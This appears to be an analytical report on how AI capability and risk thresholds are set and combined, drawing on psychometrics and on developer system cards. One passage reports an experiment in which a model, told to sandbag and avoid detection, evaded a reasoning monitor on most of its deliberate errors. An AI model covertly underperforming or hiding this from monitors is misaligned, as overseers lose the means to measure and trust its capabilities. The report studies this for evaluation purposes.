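The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by factor analysis of a century of test results. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* points out that the statistical model behind the theory is reflective, meaning that it treats test scores as effects of underlying abilities. The AGI score is instead a composite of ability scores, and the human data provide no basis for weighting each ability at 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights as prioritising breadth and accept that other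 weights could be reasonable.

In a rough sensitivity analysis, each weight can be anything from 5% to 15%, as long as the weights add up to 100%. GPT-5's score then ranges from 43.5 to 70.5, and GPT-4's from 15.5 to 38.5. GPT-5 scores higher under every weighting because it did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability. But a claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI would depend on the weights.

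Critics have focused on the zero for long-term memory storage. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues had already raised this problem, warning that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile with the score.

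Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter average. For n ability scores s_i, each from 0 to 100, the generalised mean is

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

M_p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4's score drops from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. Fourati's total of 58 for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one in the table.

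The drop is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. If any score is zero, the geometric and harmonic means are both zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, apparently one millionth of full ability. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise that mean to about 39 and Fourati's overall measure from 24 to about 36. Each thousandfold reduction in the replacement value halves the geometric mean. No test can distinguish a millionth of human memory from a hundredth, so this arbitrary value seems to have too much influence on the results.

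Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support. Benchmark scores depend on how hard the designers made the questions, so there's no reason for them to match a percentage of human ability.

Whether a strict average is right depends on how far one ability can substitute for another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers using very long inputs in place of long-term memory. This takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, but it works for shorter ones. A rule that allowed no substitution would therefore be wrong for many tasks.

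The choice of mean doesn't affect the AGI label, which requires a score of 100%, because each of these means reaches 100% only if all ten abilities do. In effect the label follows an "all" rule, and the critics are arguing about how to describe systems that don't have it yet. A risk label has to apply well before every component reaches its maximum, so the method of combining components matters a great deal.

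### When harm needs every part, or only one

Suppose each component is the probability that some condition for harm holds, and the conditions are independent. If harm requires all of them, as in an attack with several steps, the probability of harm is the product of the components. If any one condition is enough, that probability is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each condition does not hold. The four models below are invented.

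| Model | Components | Average | Harm if all four are needed | Harm if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.68 | 0 | over 0.99 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

If harm requires all four conditions, Model A is harmless and B is not, even though A has the highest average. If one condition is enough, Model C is more dangerous than D, even though C has the lowest average. An average can therefore overstate or understate risk, and no choice of weights fixes this for every profile.

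Most risk labels cover several routes to harm, and harm by any one route usually requires several things at once. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of being able to help with a serious cyberattack and a 0.1 probability of getting past its safeguards against this. For a biological attack, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The cyberattack has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45. But multiplying the probabilities gives 0.09 for the cyberattack and 0.20 for the biological attack, so the biological attack is more than twice as likely. The probability of at least one of the two is 0.27. OpenAI labels each area separately, which at least avoids averaging across the routes.

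Multiplying the components of risk still lets a low value on one offset a high value on another, but only in proportion. A model with ten million users and safeguards that stop 99% of harmful requests will answer as many harmful requests as an unprotected model with 100,000 users, if users of both make such requests at the same rate. Regulators who set a fixed standard for safeguards, without considering reach, would treat the first model as much safer.

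### A trigger for capability and a trigger for safety

The EU's systemic-risk label combines several of these components, since the criteria in Annex XIII include both capabilities and reach. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes adding tests of harmful behaviour. Like the studies by Burden and colleagues and by Hobbhahn and colleagues, it is an external study for the Joint Research Centre and not official policy.

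Vanschoren argues that capability scores alone can miss a dangerous model below the frontier, and therefore proposes a "dual trigger" made up of capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks. The safety benchmarks act as a "propensity filter", which tests for harmful behaviour directly instead of inferring it from general ability.

Testing has two tiers to save money. Every general-purpose model first takes a cheap set of general capability tests, along with efficient tests for two risks, manipulating people and escaping human control. A model that falls below the capability threshold and shows no warning signs of either risk is generally exempt from further testing, unless it is designed for or used in a sensitive field. The rest take more expensive tests for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

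The study doesn't make clear whether a model must set off both triggers or only one to get the label. Its final recommendation refers to "a combination" of high capabilities and harmful propensities, which suggests that both are needed. But the propensity filter is also meant to identify dangerous models "regardless of their general intelligence", which suggests that one is enough.

| Capability trigger | Safety trigger | Label if both are needed | Label if one is enough |
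|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

Requiring both the ability and the tendency to cause harm would conflict with Article 51, under which high-impact capabilities are sufficient on their own. It would also be a poor way to judge the risk of misuse, because a capable model that behaves well in tests still has the knowledge an attacker wants, and the attacker supplies the intention. Anyone who can retrain the model may also be able to remove the good behaviour. Requiring both makes more sense for harm that a model would cause without a malicious user, because that harm depends on both.

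Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a benchmark of prompts designed to draw out dangerous or otherwise undesirable responses. If one trigger is enough for the systemic-risk label, a safety threshold of 10% on that test alone could give the label to many models too weak to cause large-scale harm. The two triggers also overlap, because some of the safety benchmarks on Vanschoren's list, including tests of offensive cyber skill and METR's time horizon, measure ability more than tendency.

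The tiers also have a gap, because the first tier contains no test for cyberattacks or weapons. A model with modest general ability but strong cyber skills would be exempt unless someone had designed it for a sensitive field or used it in one. Yet Vanschoren cites models below the frontier that could help with cyberattacks in arguing for safety benchmarks. Adding two inexpensive tests to the first tier, one for cyber skills and one for biology, would narrow the gap. Vanschoren gives no value for either trigger and would leave the first tier's threshold to a group of experts from several disciplines. Both sets of benchmarks would probably be revised every six months.

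## How thresholds are set

Someone has to choose thresholds before Vanschoren's triggers or Hobbhahn and colleagues' single score can be used to label a model. Examination boards have long faced the same task in setting pass marks, and they have developed several procedures for it. AI developers use some of these procedures, usually without naming them.

### Comparison with a reference model or with people

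The simplest method is to give the same test to another AI model or a group of people and use their score as the threshold. The Joint Research Centre's example uses GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases its thresholds for the High level in biology on experts' answers to four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI chose these tests because it assumes that a novice who wants to build a known biological weapon is held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill. Astra refuses some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound on its score by counting refusals as successes.

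| Test | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | about the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | most common expert answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
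| Errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra reaches three of the four thresholds if refusals count as successes, and two if they don't. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, but it doesn't say how many passes are required. It also thinks that two of the tests may be saturated and that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

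The weakness of this method is that the threshold depends on whom the testers recruited and how they summarised the answers. Nothing about a biological attack makes the 80th percentile the right cutoff. The experts averaged 22.1% on the virology test, so a threshold at the average would have been nine points lower. The 80th percentile of only 12 people is also a rough estimate. If the 12 scientists were a random sample of their profession, a confidence interval of about 91% for the profession's 80th percentile would run from the sixth-best score to the best.

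### Experts who judge the questions

In education, experts often set pass marks by working through the test. In the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1971), each judge imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate gets each question right. Adding up a judge's estimates gives that judge's pass mark, and the average across the panel becomes the threshold.

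For a cyber test with five tasks, one judge might estimate a borderline High model's chances of passing each task as 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 3.0. If a second judge's estimates add up to 3.6, the average is 3.3, so a model needs to pass at least four tasks to reach the High threshold on this test.

Teachers who act as judges have met many borderline students, but hardly anyone has worked with many models on the borderline of the High label, and tasks that are hard for people can be easy for a model. Even in education, a panel of the US National Academy of Education called Angoff's method fundamentally flawed in 1993 because judges struggle to estimate a borderline student's chance of answering a question correctly, though other specialists disagreed.

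The bookmark method, which Daniel Lewis, Howard Mitzel and Donald Green introduced in 1996, spares the judges most of these estimates. The organisers use an item response model to sort the tasks from easiest to hardest. Each judge then marks the hardest task that a borderline candidate should still be able to do. "Able to do" usually means a two-thirds chance of success. For a chance r, the threshold on the ability scale is

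θ = b + log[r / (1 − r)] / a

where b and a are the marked task's difficulty and discrimination. If b is 0 and a is 2, the threshold is 0.35 for a two-thirds chance, 0 for an even chance and 0.69 for an 80% chance. If θ is normally distributed, half of all models are above 0 but only about a quarter are above 0.69. A convention that the judges may hardly notice can therefore halve the number of models that get the label, unless the judges move their bookmarks to compensate.

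### Experts who judge whole cases, and outside criteria

Judges may find it easier to assess a candidate they know than to imagine one. *Passing Scores* (1982), by Samuel Livingston and Michael Zieky, explains the contrasting-groups method, in which judges sort candidates they know into competent and not competent without looking at their test scores. The organisers then compare the two groups' scores and set the threshold at the score where a candidate is equally likely to belong to either group.

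For AI models, the judges could be red-teamers who have spent weeks with each one. If the models they call harmless average 45 on a test, the ones they call dangerous average 65, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold is 55 for groups of equal size. It rises to 66 if only one model in ten is dangerous, because a middling score then more often comes from a harmless model. So organisers who collect equal numbers of each kind for convenience will get a different threshold from those who use the real proportions. Any mistakes the judges make also affect the threshold.

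Evaluators can set the threshold using an outside criterion instead of judges. They might run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, and then find the test score that best predicts the result. A common choice is the score with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity (the share of harmless models that the test clears) minus 1.

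In an invented example, eight models are scored and then tested in the uplift study. The models with scores of 51, 60, 68 and 75 gave people real help, and those with 30, 38, 44 and 56 didn't. A threshold of 50 catches all four helpful models and wrongly flags one of the others. A threshold of 60 misses one helpful model and wrongly flags none. Youden's index is 0.75 for both, so it gives no reason to prefer either threshold, even though they are ten points apart. Larger samples would help, but uplift studies are slow and there are few frontier models to run them on. For the most serious harms, there is no outcome to predict, and the uplift study is itself a stand-in for one.

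### Working back from an attack

A developer can also start with the harm. It describes an attack, works out how well a model would have to perform for the attack to become likely enough to matter, and finds the test score that corresponds to that level. In the eight-step network attack with one try per step, a model that succeeds at 75% of individual tries completes the whole attack 10% of the time. If the developer will tolerate at most 10%, the threshold is 75%.

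Readers can inspect the reasoning, which is an advantage over using a percentile. But the threshold depends heavily on assumptions about the target. If defenders allow three tries at each step instead of one, it falls from 75% to 37%.

The last step, from a level of ability to a test result, also needs a convention. Irregular defines a model's capability level as the difficulty at which its success curve crosses a preset rate, so the level depends on the rate chosen. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of tasks at level 2, 60% at level 3, 25% at level 4 and 5% at level 5. Its capability level is about 4.8 if the preset rate is 10%, but only 3.3 if it is 50%, the rate METR uses for its headline time horizons.

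Using a low success rate as the threshold makes sense when an attacker can keep trying. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A low threshold makes less sense when the first failure alerts the defenders. Irregular admits that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but defends it as a practical necessity.

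A threat model often determines which tests a developer runs but not the thresholds on them. OpenAI's Critical level in biology concerns experts who want to create a novel threat, so OpenAI chose four tests of biological design. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The threshold is an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) of 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI chose the threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the link between 0.60 and the ability to create a new pathogen rests on the experts' intuition. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and admits that it was difficult to set.

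### A threshold from the costs of error

None of these methods requires an explicit judgment of how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to label a harmless one as dangerous, whereas decision theory starts with that judgment.

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model is dangerous. Applying the label is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Withholding the label is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). The label is the cheaper choice when

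(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

Adding p × C(false alarm) to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Apply the label when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| the same | 0.50 |
| 4 times | 0.20 |
| 9 times | 0.10 |
| 19 times | 0.05 |
| 99 times | 0.01 |

The rule depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so no one has to measure the harm of either error separately. It can also set how many tests a model must pass to be labelled dangerous. In the earlier example with six tests, where one model in ten is dangerous, the probability of danger is 0.4% after two passes, 43% after three and 99.2% after four. A developer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore require three passes, while one who thinks the two errors are equally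 bad should require four. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, the probability after three passes is 6%, so the first developer should also require four.

Thresholds chosen in other ways also imply a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is. Maximising Youden's index is the same as minimising expected loss when a miss is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the share of models that are dangerous. The ratio is nine if one model in ten is dangerous and 99 if one in a hundred is. An evaluator who uses the index because it looks neutral sets this ratio unintentionally.

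The rule's weakness is that its inputs are disputed or hard to estimate. A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers, while a miss mostly harms other people, so the parties will disagree about the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm. The loss from a miss should also include only the harm that the label would have prevented. If the label's safeguards stop half the harm, a ratio of nine becomes 4.5 and the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.18. With so few models to learn from, an evaluator also can't reliably tell a probability of 1% from one of 5%. The formula seems more useful for exposing disagreements about losses than for producing an exact threshold.

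### Ruling a capability in or out

Evaluators can avoid claiming too much precision by using two thresholds, as in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) for how developers report chemical and biological benchmark tests. A score that reaches the "rule in" threshold implies high confidence that a model has a capability at a concerning level, and one that meets the "rule out" threshold implies high confidence that the model doesn't.

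For full credit under STREAM, a developer has to publish and justify the score ranges for each test that matters to its safety assessment. It also has to disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to choose beforehand because that promotes impartiality. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer who chose the ranges afterwards can still get full credit by disclosing that.

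In one worked example, a model takes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science graduates without specialist training score 60%. The test is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has it and calls for further tests. The example therefore has a rule-out threshold but no rule-in threshold, as expected for an easy test. A very hard test would have only a rule-in threshold, because passing it would be strong evidence of the capability but failing it would prove little.

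Even a test that can do both leaves many models in between. In the contrasting-groups example, with equal numbers of harmless and dangerous models, the probability of danger falls below 5% at a score of about 40 and rises above 95% at about 70. Although the groups' averages are two standard deviations apart, a large difference, about two thirds of the models score between 40 and 70.

So the developer needs a default for models that it can neither rule in nor rule out. Labelling only the models that have been ruled in sets the probability threshold at 95%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Labelling every model that the developer "cannot rule out" sets the threshold at 5%, which makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

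OpenAI attached no probability to those words when it used them about Astra, so outsiders can't tell how it weighed missed risks against false alarms. A rule of this kind still gives developers a good incentive to test thoroughly. Weak or incomplete tests rule out fewer models, so a company can't escape the duties by testing less.

Ruling out a capability also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But OpenAI concludes that it probably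 could not reliably detect covert sandbagging, which weakens every threshold that rules out a capability based on a low score.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI used a verbal threshold for its cyber decision about Astra, whereas it used a numerical one in biology. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published both conditions on August 7, more than three weeks before the decision.

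The indicators were four public benchmarks, two internal ones, attacks that OpenAI's experts supervised, and outside tests by Irregular. The text of the system card compares Astra's results with its predecessor's but doesn't give a threshold score for Critical on any of these tests.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of programs, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
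| Attacks on software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The hardest challenges in Irregular's set | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These results show that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a large improvement is not one of the conditions. The expert-led tests are closer to the definition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They were not allowed to offer ideas, and Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took control of a hardened operating system from an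 ordinary user account within 12 hours.

Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings can both be right because the targets and conditions differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. But someone had to decide how much weight to give each finding, and whether one browser and one operating system, together with the flaws Astra found elsewhere, amount to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI says it based its verdict on the investigation as a whole.

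A strict reader of the first condition could have asked for more targets. Calling the model Critical still seems right if wrongly withholding the label is much worse than wrongly applying it, because the two expert-led attacks are hard to explain unless Astra has most of the ability in question. But this is a judgement about evidence, and another committee with the same table could have kept its conclusion at "cannot rule out".

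### How Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic decided how to label Claude Opus 5.5 mainly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026), published on September 22, treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The executive summary gives two reasons for not assigning CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the whole set of chemical and biological evaluations. It also did no better on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 and that limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

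The summary gives no scores or numerical thresholds to support these reasons. The word "disqualifying" suggests something close to an "all" rule, under which one serious weakness keeps a model out of CB-2 however well it does elsewhere. Such a rule fits a threat in which a single missing skill would stop the project. The decision then depends on which weaknesses count as disqualifying and how sure Anthropic is that users couldn't work around them.

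Anthropic appears to have made it a policy to rely less on fixed score thresholds. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that the February 2026 version of the company's safety policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

Comparison with an earlier model is quick and reuses what the developer learned from assessing that model. But Opus 5.5's label can be no sounder than the judgement about Mythos 5.1, and a series of comparisons can drift. If each new model scores 3 points higher than the last, each step is modest, but the fifth new model is 15 points above the original. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking whether specific weaknesses persist, which is a yes-or-no question. Also comparing every new model with a fixed reference would guard against drift better.

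### Thresholds that move

The wording of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, has also changed. Anthropic lists the update among its policy changes in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks company policies, the older text covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer text applies only if a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

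Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but a model that speeds up a team of experts without replacing any of them seems to fit the old description better than the new one. Anthropic says it kept Opus 5.5 out of CB-2 because the model has limited ability to replace scarce experts, a reason that matches the new wording.

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold moves by design as those models improve. For example, a model that scores 60 meets the definition when 60 is the best score in the world, but no longer meets it once another model scores 80, even though the first model is as capable as before. Read literally, the definition also excludes a model slightly behind the leader, even if both could help someone cause a catastrophe.

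A relative threshold can be justified when anyone can use a stronger model, because a weaker one then adds little danger and regulators with limited staff have reason to concentrate on the newest systems. This argument fails when the strongest models have strict safeguards and an older one is free to download. The older model may then be the greater risk, but a relative threshold would remove its label.

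The Act's presumption about training computation in Article 51, by contrast, uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which applies until the Commission amends it. More models exceed this threshold as training runs grow, so it matches the relative definition less closely over time. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold has to argue that the model is an exception, even if the model has fallen well behind the frontier.

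The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines levels by human ability instead. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) has nine scales, including language, problem solving and vision, each with five levels. The top level corresponds to the full range of human ability in that area. The OECD placed the best language systems of late 2024 at level 3 for language, and that rating doesn't fall when a better system appears. Officials can therefore compare ratings from different years, which a frontier-based definition makes very difficult.

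With fixed levels, experts must still decide whether a system fits a verbal description, and a scale that ends at human ability can't distinguish between systems that exceed it. The OECD's levels also don't describe danger or come with duties, so a regulator using them would have to choose the level at which duties begin.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by fixing the threshold at a leading model's score on a given date. OpenAI does something similar for High capability in biology when it compares the help a model provides with the help that tools available in 2021 provided. This baseline stays the same even if later tools provide more help.

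### Whether every threshold is arbitrary

The educational researcher Gene Glass wrote *Standards and Criteria* (1978) when American states were introducing minimum competency tests for school pupils. He reviewed the available methods for setting a pass mark and argued that all of them were arbitrary, because each either picked a number outright or derived it from arbitrary premises. He also cited evidence that different methods gave very different pass marks for the same test. He thought it safer to ask whether performance was improving or declining, which requires no absolute standard.

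James Popham replied in the same year, in *As Always, Provocative*, that Glass had confused two senses of "arbitrary". A decision can be arbitrary because someone made it carelessly or on a whim, or merely because it rests on judgement. Pass marks are always arbitrary in the second sense, but they aren't capricious if a panel sets them by studying the test, looking at data and discussing its reasons.

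Two careful panels that use different methods can still set different pass marks. A candidate who scores between those marks then passes or fails because of the choice of method.

Michael Kane gave a fuller reply in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (1994). He separates the performance standard, a description of how good is good enough, from the passing score, a number on a test. Setting a passing score then requires evidence that the standard suits the purpose of the decision and that people who reach the score have met the standard. This evidence can come from how the panel worked, the consistency of its judgements and comparisons with outside measures. It can show that a passing score is far too high or too low, but it cannot prove that 54% is right and 53% is wrong, because there is no true value to discover.

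Kane's distinction helps show where the AI labels need support. Few people would dispute that a model able to break into many hardened systems by itself deserves strict controls, so OpenAI's standard for Critical cyber capability suits its purpose. The claim that Astra's test results meet that standard is easier to dispute. OpenAI has numerical thresholds for High capability in biology, but justifying them requires evidence that a model that scores as well as an 80th-percentile expert on a written test gives a novice real help in a laboratory. Uplift studies could provide that evidence, and could also show that the thresholds should be higher or lower.

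Glass's preference for measuring change is less helpful for AI developers than for schools. A school can respond to a falling average by degrees, but a developer has to decide whether to release a particular model, and knowing that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't settle that. His objection still applies when a label depends on which of several reasonable methods the developer picked. A developer can check this by setting the threshold in two ways and seeing whether the label changes. On OpenAI's virology test, Astra's 55.8% is well above both the experts' average of 22.1% and the 80th percentile of 31%, so it passes with either threshold.

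## Wrong and unstable labels near a threshold

On the virology test, an error of a few points wouldn't have changed GPT-6 Astra's result, but for a model closer to a threshold, a second run of the same test could give a different label.

Testing programmes measure this problem with classification accuracy and classification consistency. Accuracy is the probability that a candidate's label matches their true score, which is their average over endless repetitions of the test. Consistency is the probability that two separate evaluations give the same label. *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory* (Lee, 2008) gives formulas for both. If a model has probability p of getting the label each time, its consistency is p² + (1 − p)², the chance of getting it twice plus the chance of missing it twice. Its accuracy is p if its true score is above the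 threshold and 1 − p if it is below.

Under the earlier rule "at least three of five", a model half a unit above the threshold gets the label 83% of the time. The label's accuracy is therefore 83%, but its consistency, the chance that two evaluations agree, is only 72%. For a model exactly at the threshold, that chance is 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with an error-free version of the same test, so misplacing the threshold doesn't lower it.

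### Estimates from a single evaluation

Few programmes can test everybody twice, so statisticians estimate both numbers from one round of testing. Rudner (2005), in *Expected Classification Accuracy*, assumes that a candidate's observed scores are normally distributed around the true score θ, with a standard deviation equal to the test's standard error, SE. For a threshold c, the chance of getting the label is

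P(label | θ) = Φ((θ − c) / SE)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. Averaging over all candidates gives the accuracy of the whole test. For a ten-question state reading test with five score categories, Rudner found an expected accuracy of 81.4%. The agency in charge recognised that individual scores wouldn't be accurate enough and reported only group results.

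Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, offer a method that also works for weighted composites. They ask how many separate right-or-wrong questions would give a test with the same reliability. For scores from 0 to 1 with mean μ, variance σ² and reliability r, the answer is

n = [μ(1 − μ) − rσ²] / [σ²(1 − r)]

A composite with a mean of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.87 behaves like a test of about 75 questions. Livingston and Lewis then estimate the distribution of true scores, use the binomial distribution to predict how a system with each true score would do on another version of the test, and calculate how often the two labels agree. In their check, most estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values.

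Estimates of how consistently a test assigns labels depend on what counts as repeating the test. On one mathematics test, consistency was about 0.88 under Lee's item response models, which treat a new version as having questions with exactly the same difficulty and discrimination. It was 0.855 under Livingston and Lewis's method, which lets the questions vary at random. AI evaluators face the same choice: they can run the same questions again to measure how much a model's answers vary, or write new questions to also measure how much the result depended on the old ones.

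Many labels can change even when a test's reliability is high. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, split an 80-question test into two matched halves and compared 3,000 people's scores on them. The scores correlated at 0.874, and about 30% of people passed. If the scores are normally distributed, these figures imply that about 14% of people get different labels from the two halves, and nearly a quarter of those who pass one half fail the other.

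The methods of Rudner and of Livingston and Lewis each apply to a single score. *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores* (Douglas and Mislevy, 2010) argues that such methods are unsuitable for decisions that combine several measures, and proposes simulation instead. The evaluator fits a measurement model, generates repeated sets of scores from it, and applies the full decision rule to each set.

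Suppose the six scores in the invented cybersecurity profile are the true ones, and a new evaluation adds an independent random error to each, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Under the rule "average of 55 or more", the model gets the High label 99% of the time, because its true average is 60 and the errors partly cancel. Under "at least four of six", it gets the label only 71% of the time. It can pass only four of the tests, so it needs all four, and its true score passes one of them, working for hours without help, by only 3 points.

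### Stable rankings and unstable labels

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their proposed single capability score by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, to every benchmark score. The rank correlation between the model rankings before and after was 0.91, so about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. They take this as evidence that the method is robust.

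A rank correlation doesn't show how many labels changed. The calculation that follows isn't in their study. It uses their published formula, treats the scores in their table as true, and keeps the weights and the threshold of 0.993 fixed. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the noise in the combined score has a standard deviation of

0.05 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) = 0.05 × 5.16 = 0.26

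Mistral Large's score of 0.942 is 0.051 below the threshold, or about 0.20 standard deviations, so it gains the label 42% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B's score of 1.108 is 0.115 above the threshold, or about 0.45 standard deviations, so it loses the label 33% of the time.

| Model | Combined score | Label | Chance of a changed label, noise of 0.05 | Chance of a changed label, noise of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
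| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.337 | yes | 9% | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.108 | yes | 33% | 19% |
| Mistral Large | 0.942 | no | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.798 | no | 23% | 7% |
| Nova Pro | 0.739 | no | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.523 | no | 3% | under 0.1% |

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their perturbations as large, so the last column shows results with half the noise. The rank correlation rises to 0.97, but Mistral Large still receives the wrong label about a third of the time.

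On average across all 33 models, about 95% of labels stay the same even with the larger noise, and the reliability of the combined score is about 0.98. Both figures are high because the models differ so widely that most are far from the threshold. Lee found the same pattern in school tests, where consistency was always lowest near a cut score. A developer who reports only average consistency therefore doesn't show how consistent the labels are for models near the threshold, which are the labels people will dispute.

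Labels can change even when the ranking doesn't. Subtracting 5 points from every model's score on every benchmark preserves the ranking but lowers each combined score by 0.51. If the threshold stays at 0.993, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 1.5 Flash lose the label.

### Errors in one direction

That drop of 0.51 is twice the standard deviation that random noise of the same size produces, because errors in the same direction add up instead of cancelling. Repeating the evaluation also doesn't average these errors out.

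DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of the 33 models, while DeepSeek-V3 came fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Another run with the same token limit would probably have produced the same low scores, so the label would have been consistent but wrong. R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro is also below the proposal's illustrative minimum of 65%, so a regulator who used the minimum scores would have stopped testing it after one benchmark.

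Weak elicitation and sandbagging lower scores, while contamination raises them. Faults in the test itself can raise or lower them. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects examples from tests of AI agents. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, broken checks made agents look 28% worse on the Chrome browser section.

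Caban argues that such faults compound. An agent evaluation has to create tasks, imitate the users or environment, and grade the results, and Caban proposes the bound

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

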